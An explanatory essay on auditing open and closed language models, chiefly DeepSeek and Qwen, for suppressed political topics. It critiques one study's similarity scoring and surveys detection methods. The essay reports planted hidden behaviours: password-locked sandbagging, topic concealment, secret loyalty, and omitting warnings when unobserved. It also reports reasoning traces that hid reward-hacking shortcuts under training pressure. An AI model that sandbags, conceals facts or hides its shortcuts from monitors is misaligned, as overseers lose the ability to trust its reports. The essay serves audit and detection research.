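The second test is based on a mistaken view of how R1 works. Qiu and colleagues believed that R1 passes its reasoning to a base model, which then writes the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical paper, describes a single model that writes the reasoning and then the answer. V3 and R1 share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, so their answers could differ even if nothing had been suppressed.

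V3 also had a different task. It received a page of someone else's notes, apparently without the original question, and may have reviewed the notes instead of answering. The words most often missing from R1's answers fit this explanation well. For events, they included "comment", "dimension", "suggestion", "objective" and "improve", words a reader might use to assess a draft, though "comment" may instead come from the researchers' request. The paper doesn't list the missing words for the baseline topics, so readers can't tell how many of these words would also be missing from answers about, say, the Nobel Prize in Physics.

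V3 can also hide omissions, because it comes from the same company. If both models omit a death toll, the expected answer will lack it too.

There is a further problem with the similarity scores. Qiu and colleagues used TF-IDF, a standard method that gives more weight to words that appear in few texts. Their printed formula multiplies a word's frequency by

ln[N / (1 + n)]

where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. They compared two texts at a time, so N is 2. A word found in only one text gets a weight of ln(2/2), which is zero, and a word found in both gets ln(2/3), about −0.41. The formula therefore ignores every word that one answer contains and the other lacks, which are the words an audit of omissions most needs.

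Suppose the expected answer is "police killed ten protesters" and the actual answer is "police restored order". The printed formula gives weight only to "police", so the two answers get a perfect similarity of 1. A common alternative, ln[(1 + N)/(1 + n)] + 1, gives 0.17.

The researchers' code probably used something like the alternative, since the paper states that all the weights are zero or higher, and the printed formula can give negative weights. But the paper doesn't link to any code, so readers can't confirm this. The similarity scores are hard to rely on until someone recalculates them. The relevance scores and word counts don't use the formula.

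A better test would use R1 for both answers. Anyone with enough computing power can download the model, insert the saved reasoning after the original question and generate the answer 20 times. If the reasoning mentions a death toll and 18 of the 20 answers leave it out, while answers about foreign disasters usually keep the toll, a difference between models cannot explain the omission.

Running the model independently also removes any filter on DeepSeek's servers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in the official app that interrupt or overwrite responses about subjects such as Tiananmen. An omission that persists without those filters must come from the model. Qiu and colleagues used the company's servers, so they could not tell whether an omission came from the model or from a filter.

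### Whether to trust the reasoning

DeepSeek's reasoning is like a draft, so it may include a false claim that the model rightly leaves out of its answer, or a detail too minor for a short answer. An auditor should therefore check each omitted claim against reliable sources and measure how often the model omits comparable claims about control topics.

More seriously, information may also be missing from the reasoning. Suppose an auditor has a checklist of 100 facts for each of the following cases.

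| Case | In the reasoning | In the answer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control topics | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Suppression between reasoning and answer | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| Suppression that also affects the reasoning | 15 | 12 | 80% |

Users see 12 facts in both cases of suppression. But in the last case, the answer keeps the same share of the reasoning as answers on control topics do, so comparing the two doesn't reveal a problem. Only the checklist reveals the shortfall, and it can't show whether the model suppressed the other facts or lacked them.

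Qiu and colleagues found that about a quarter of the historical topics triggered censorship, yet the expected and actual answers for history were consistently similar. The researchers suggest that the reasoning had already moved away from the question, because of either a filter or biased training data.

R1's training could have had this effect. Near the end of training, DeepSeek rewarded the model for helpful and harmless responses. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final answer, but the harmlessness reward also covered the reasoning. DeepSeek based the harmlessness reward on 106,000 prompts, with responses labelled safe or unsafe under its own guidelines. If some political content counted as unsafe under those guidelines, training would have discouraged the model from writing it in either its reasoning or its answers.

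DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version, started from the same base model as R1 but received rewards only for accuracy and format. If its reasoning about a protest regularly included facts that were missing from R1's, a gap in the base model's knowledge would be an unlikely explanation for the omissions. The comparison could not show that the harmlessness reward caused them, though, because R1 also went through other training that R1-Zero did not.

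### Training pressure on the reasoning

Google analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Google looked for shortcuts, which are ways to get a high score without doing the task as intended. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

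Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, so the model was still taking them. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in discussion in the other run.

On these figures, if the number of shortcuts had risen by the same 26%, from 100 to 126, about 89 would have appeared in the reasoning at the start and 80 at the end. Someone who counted only those shortcuts would have wrongly reported a 10% improvement.

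Google's model was learning to hide shortcuts rather than political facts, and one small run can't show how strong the effect would be in DeepSeek, but the mechanism could be similar. If a company penalised sensitive subjects in the reasoning, its model might look more open on Qiu and colleagues' test, because there would be less for the answer to leave out. A fall in the number of zero scores from one version to the next therefore wouldn't show, on its own, that the answers had become more open.

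Companies can accidentally expose a model's reasoning to this kind of pressure. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the system that assigned rewards during training. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Such exposure makes the reasoning less dependable as an independent record, though the rewards may not have discouraged openness.

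A model might also change its reasoning because it detects that someone is reading it. OpenAI finds that reasoning is generally easy to monitor today, but has begun testing whether models can deliberately reshape it. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any other current model on CoTControl, a test of how well models can control their reasoning. Because models differ in this ability, an auditing method that worked on R1 may not work as well on others.

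### Newer DeepSeek models

The later paper *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) also found that R1 tended to override its reasoning when answering sensitive questions about Chinese history and politics. It doesn't establish how often newer versions do this, and because it measured political bias, it doesn't provide a comparable rate of omission.

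The China Media Project (2025) describes a test of R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1, by the website SpeechMap.ai. SpeechMap.ai asked several Chinese models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model sorted the replies into categories that included "complete" and "evasive". This catches evasive answers that the relevance score would miss because they repeat the topic's words. Comparing each evasive reply with the model's reasoning would then show whether the reasoning contained the missing information.

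Casademunt and colleagues got a model to answer truthfully more often by showing it examples of the kind of response they wanted, or by removing the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The strongest methods that required no retraining also worked on R1-0528. If a model gives a fact under these conditions but omits it from an ordinary answer, ignorance is an unlikely explanation, even if the fact never appears in the model's reasoning. The auditor still has to verify the fact, because changing the prompt can produce new errors.

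Repeating Qiu and colleagues' audit on DeepSeek-V3.2 would be technically simple. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), a study of evasive political answers, used a mode of V3.2 that returns the reasoning separately from the final answer. An auditor could send the original 646 topics and a larger set of harmless Chinese ones, then compare the facts in the reasoning and the answer instead of the words.

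*Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that R1 may stop reasoning step by step when part of a question is politically sensitive. An auditor should record responses without usable reasoning separately, because excluding them could remove the most heavily suppressed topics from the results. If the reasoning disappears for 30 of 100 sensitive topics but only 2 of 100 control topics, that difference is evidence of special treatment.

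The method is harder to use on models whose developers keep the reasoning private. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that Gemini returns only the final output by default and can add a summary of its reasoning on request. A fact missing from both the summary and the answer might still have been in the full reasoning. With an open-weight model, researchers can also examine the internal activity that produces the text, which may reveal a suppressed subject even if the model never writes about it.

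## Searching open models for suppressed topics nobody has listed

Most audits of AI assistants start from topics that someone already suspects are suppressed. Pan and Xu used 145 questions, and Qiu and colleagues used 646 topics. An assistant that quietly avoided a mining accident missing from both lists would pass both audits. Citizen Lab reduced this problem for search engines by testing the text of new articles, but a language model may have no trigger words to find.

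Asking an assistant about 10,000 topics takes little effort, but checking the answers for missing facts takes a lot of work because each topic needs its own checklist. With an open-weight model, researchers can measure the internal activity that each question produces, then read only the answers where that activity looks unusual.

### Training a copy of a model's ordinary behaviour

A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each list contains 3,584 numbers.

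In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) compared a suspect model's activations with those of an anchor model that they assumed did not have the hidden behaviour.

1. They ran the suspect on thousands of ordinary prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and recorded its activations.
2. They trained the anchor to produce the same activations on those prompts.
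3. They gave both models a separate set of test prompts and measured how much their activations still differed at the end of each prompt, before either model had written an answer.
4. They ranked groups of test prompts by this leftover difference.

The method depends on training prompts that rarely trigger the hidden behaviour. The anchor then learns to copy how the suspect handles recipes and homework, but not how it handles a suppressed subject. If a large difference remains between the two models on a prompt, the suspect processes that prompt in a way the anchor could not learn from ordinary examples. The difference doesn't show that the suspect's answer leaves anything out.

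The researchers measured the difference both as a distance and as an angle. If each list had only two numbers, and the suspect model produced (6, 8) while the copy produced (3, 4), the distance would be √(3² + 4²), or 5, but the angle would be zero because the two lists are in proportion.

The test prompts don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 to reply with quotations from the villain Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Calm questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about other fiction both scored far above average, although neither triggered the quotations. Similarly, a screen might flag a suppressed scandal through questions about the people involved.

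An auditor doesn't have to suspect a topic, but at least one prompt has to be close to it. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, most of which Claude Opus 4.7 wrote to cover a broad range of everyday requests. One group covered politically sensitive topics in China.

### Scoring the ranking

Claude also rated how relevant each group was to each hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. The ranking score, known as nDCG, rewards a method for putting relevant groups near the top:

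score = Σ [relevance / log₂(rank + 1)] ÷ the same sum for a perfect ranking

A group ranked first counts for its full relevance, one ranked second for 63% of it, and one ranked seventh for a third.

Suppose two groups are relevant, with ratings of 9 and 4. A perfect ranking puts them first and second, for a sum of 9 + 4 × 0.63, or 11.52. If they come second and 227th instead, the sum is 9 × 0.63 + 4 × 0.13, or about 6.19. The score is 6.19/11.52, or 0.54.

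This example probably matches the real result for Qwen2.5. The paper doesn't list the ratings, but ratings of 9 and 4 reproduce all four ranking scores it gives for that model when the group on Chinese politics is second by distance and seventh by angle. The paper's appendix puts the group first, perhaps because it describes a different run. Either way, an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have found it, so a ranking that scores only 0.54 can still be useful.

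### Planted and real behaviour

The method was much better at finding behaviour that researchers had deliberately built into a model.

| Suspect model | Behaviour | Score by distance | Score by angle | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Planted underperformance on tests | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 | Possible political censorship | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek | Possible political censorship | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

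Researchers had trained the Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. DeepSeek's scores were only about one standard deviation above the random average, and neither measure ranked a relevant group in the top ten.

The DeepSeek result is weak evidence about the company's current assistants. The model checked for suppression was an early 7-billion-parameter one, described in the paper as a base version, meaning it had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. If DeepSeek adds political restrictions during that later training, this model may have had few to detect.

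The Qwen2.5 result is more informative because the researchers ran the same procedure on Meta's Llama 2 as a control. In Llama 2, the group on Chinese politics scored below average, so training a model to be an assistant doesn't always produce the effect. The comparison can't show that Alibaba intended it.

Real suppression may be harder to find because it is more diffuse. Haselhorst and colleagues planted each behaviour with a few hundred examples of one narrow condition, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. A company's rules may cover many subjects and work inconsistently, as when Qwen3 occasionally gave Casademunt and colleagues the correct facts. If suppression is broad enough to affect the ordinary prompts used to train the copy, the copy will learn it too, and the difference between it and the suspect will shrink. If a fact was missing from the suspect's training text, there may be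 no unusual processing to detect.

An anchor with the same political gaps as the suspect could cancel the signal. One from an unrelated company might avoid this, but when the researchers used a Llama anchor to examine two planted behaviours in Qwen2.5, the scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48.

Another method is to look for concepts that two models represent differently. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) trained software to break down the activations of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B into "features", patterns that often correspond to recognisable ideas. They reserved some features for each model alone. One of Qwen's corresponded to alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and one of Llama's to American exceptionalism.

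They then strengthened or weakened these features. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it wrote propaganda when they strengthened the party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. This is better evidence than a leftover difference because it shows that the feature affects the model's answers.

However, most of the reserved features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and Jiralerspong and Bricken already expected the political ones from earlier research. The party feature appeared in every training run, but narrower features, such as one about Hong Kong's status, appeared only in some. Unlisted topics are likely to be narrow too, so a single run may miss them.

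### Searching for refusals

*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for topics that a model refuses to discuss. A program prompts the model to name sensitive subjects, then uses each one to find related subjects, so the list comes from the model instead of the auditor. To check a subject, the program has the model write six requests about it, submits them, and keeps the subject if the model refuses at least half.

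The researchers tested the search on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data cover 36 types of request it should refuse. The search found 30 of them, or 83%, by the paper's category breakdown (the abstract gives 31). Asking the model directly what it would refuse found 28 and took fewer prompts. The search was more useful on a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, where it found refusals about Taiwan, protests and other Chinese political subjects that direct questions had missed.

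A search that looks for refusals can easily miss omissions. If a model answers all six requests about a protest but never mentions the deaths, the program discards the subject. An auditor could check the answers against a list of facts instead, but the model might never name the protest as a sensitive topic to test.

### Testing auditors on planted suppression

Nobody has a complete list of what a commercial model suppresses, so researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and measure how often auditors find it. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) ran the test closest to topic suppression in *Seamless Deception*. They made models conceal their knowledge of athletes, politicians, cities, wars or philosophy, then asked them for short stories on unrelated subjects. A detector trained on other models hiding other topics was then used to identify which stories came from a model that was concealing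 something, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

The detector was right more than 95% of the time when the researchers had trained a model to conceal a topic, but it usually failed when they had only instructed the model to do so. Even a detector trained on stories from the same model was right at most 73% of the time, and it did no better than chance on models with 70 billion parameters or more, including GPT-5. Ten graduate students averaged 70% accuracy for trained concealment and 64% for instructed concealment.

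The high figure for trained concealment may overstate how detectable real suppression is. Training made the models' writing more repetitive and less fluent, so the detector may have detected that damage rather than anything specific to concealment. A company that trained its model more carefully might avoid this damage.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested an automated investigator on 56 models with 14 planted behaviours. It could make ten guesses about each model, and with ordinary chat alone, one of them was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which generated many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%, while tools that read activations helped less. The researchers warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge diffusely.

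One of the 14 behaviours was withholding information from users who might harm animals, and the investigator found it in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. This result may not carry over to quiet suppression, because the models also expressed strong concern for animals, which gave the investigator a clue.

Omission can be much harder to find when it has no such side effect. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to leave out obvious dangers only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review the answer. They tried ten ways of exposing this without those instructions, collecting 100 answers for each, but could not distinguish the model from a control that always gave warnings.

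Retraining only 5% of each model's parameters on answers that omitted dangers did separate the two models, because the planted model learned to omit dangers faster than the control. The auditor has to know which behaviour to put in the examples, so the method can confirm a suspicion but not discover a topic. It could be useful as a second test after a broad screen.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) also found that knowing what to look for mattered. Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions. Five prompting techniques detected nothing until the auditors knew who the politician was, and even then the detection rate for each model and technique was between 0 and 17%.

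### False alarms in a large screen

When an auditor screens thousands of topics, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. At a 1% false-positive rate, 10,000 harmless topics yield 100 false alarms. If the screen also includes 20 suppressed topics and catches 80% of them, only 16 of the 116 alarms are real.

Error rates of this size are realistic. Rager and colleagues flag a topic when a model refuses at least three of six requests about it. If a model refused 10% of harmless requests at random, this rule would wrongly flag about 1.6% of harmless topics, or 160 in 10,000.

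Hits therefore need a second test on fresh prompts. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, the 116 alarms in the first example fall to about 14, of which 13 are real, but the auditor misses seven of the 20 suppressed topics instead of four. Reusing the original prompts would remove far fewer false alarms, because a badly worded question can cause false alarms in both tests. The second test should also measure something different. For example, after an activation screen, the auditor could check the answers against a list of expected facts.

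Rankings require the same caution, because some groups will rank highest even if the model suppresses nothing. With 518 groups, the top 5% always contains about 26.

Control models also help auditors avoid false alarms. In one of Lamerton and Roger's tests, the auditors knew which politician the loyalty was to and what conditions activated it. They saw apparently loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% of those with the same model before training. Without that control, the 40% would have looked like a successful detection. Automated judges can add more false alarms. The researchers checked 50 of their judge's decisions by hand and found five errors, all of them false alarms.

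### When only a public interface is available

If a company offers a model only through a website or app, outsiders cannot compare activations, retrain part of the model, remove a hidden instruction or keep an old version for later tests. Rager and colleagues' search requires some control over how a response begins. Anthropic's developer interface offered that control in 2025, but OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's did not.

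Auditors with less access to a model can sometimes compensate by asking it more questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied how much of a model an auditor could see, how many queries they could make and how large a detector they could train. Queries and computing power mattered most for measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. Access mattered most for detecting whether a developer had replaced a model's real response with another. For detecting lies by language models, seeing one layer of activations gave most of the benefit of access. Further access did not always help when the detector had not been trained on that kind of lie.

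Their study didn't cover topic suppression. Comparing answers on suspected and control topics resembles the first task, so an auditor with only public access could probably do it well by asking enough questions. Finding an unlisted topic that way is harder, because the auditor has to think of a relevant question and then notice what is missing from the answer.

A downloaded model may differ from the service people use, so testing only the download can miss censorship in the service. The download doesn't include the company's filters or hidden instructions, and the company may run a compressed version to save computing power. Rager and colleagues examined a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity had retrained to remove censorship. The full version refused none of ten groups of politically sensitive Chinese topics, but a compressed version refused all ten. A Perplexity engineer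 confirmed that the company's service for developers had been running a compressed version, a problem the company had fixed by 8 April 2025.
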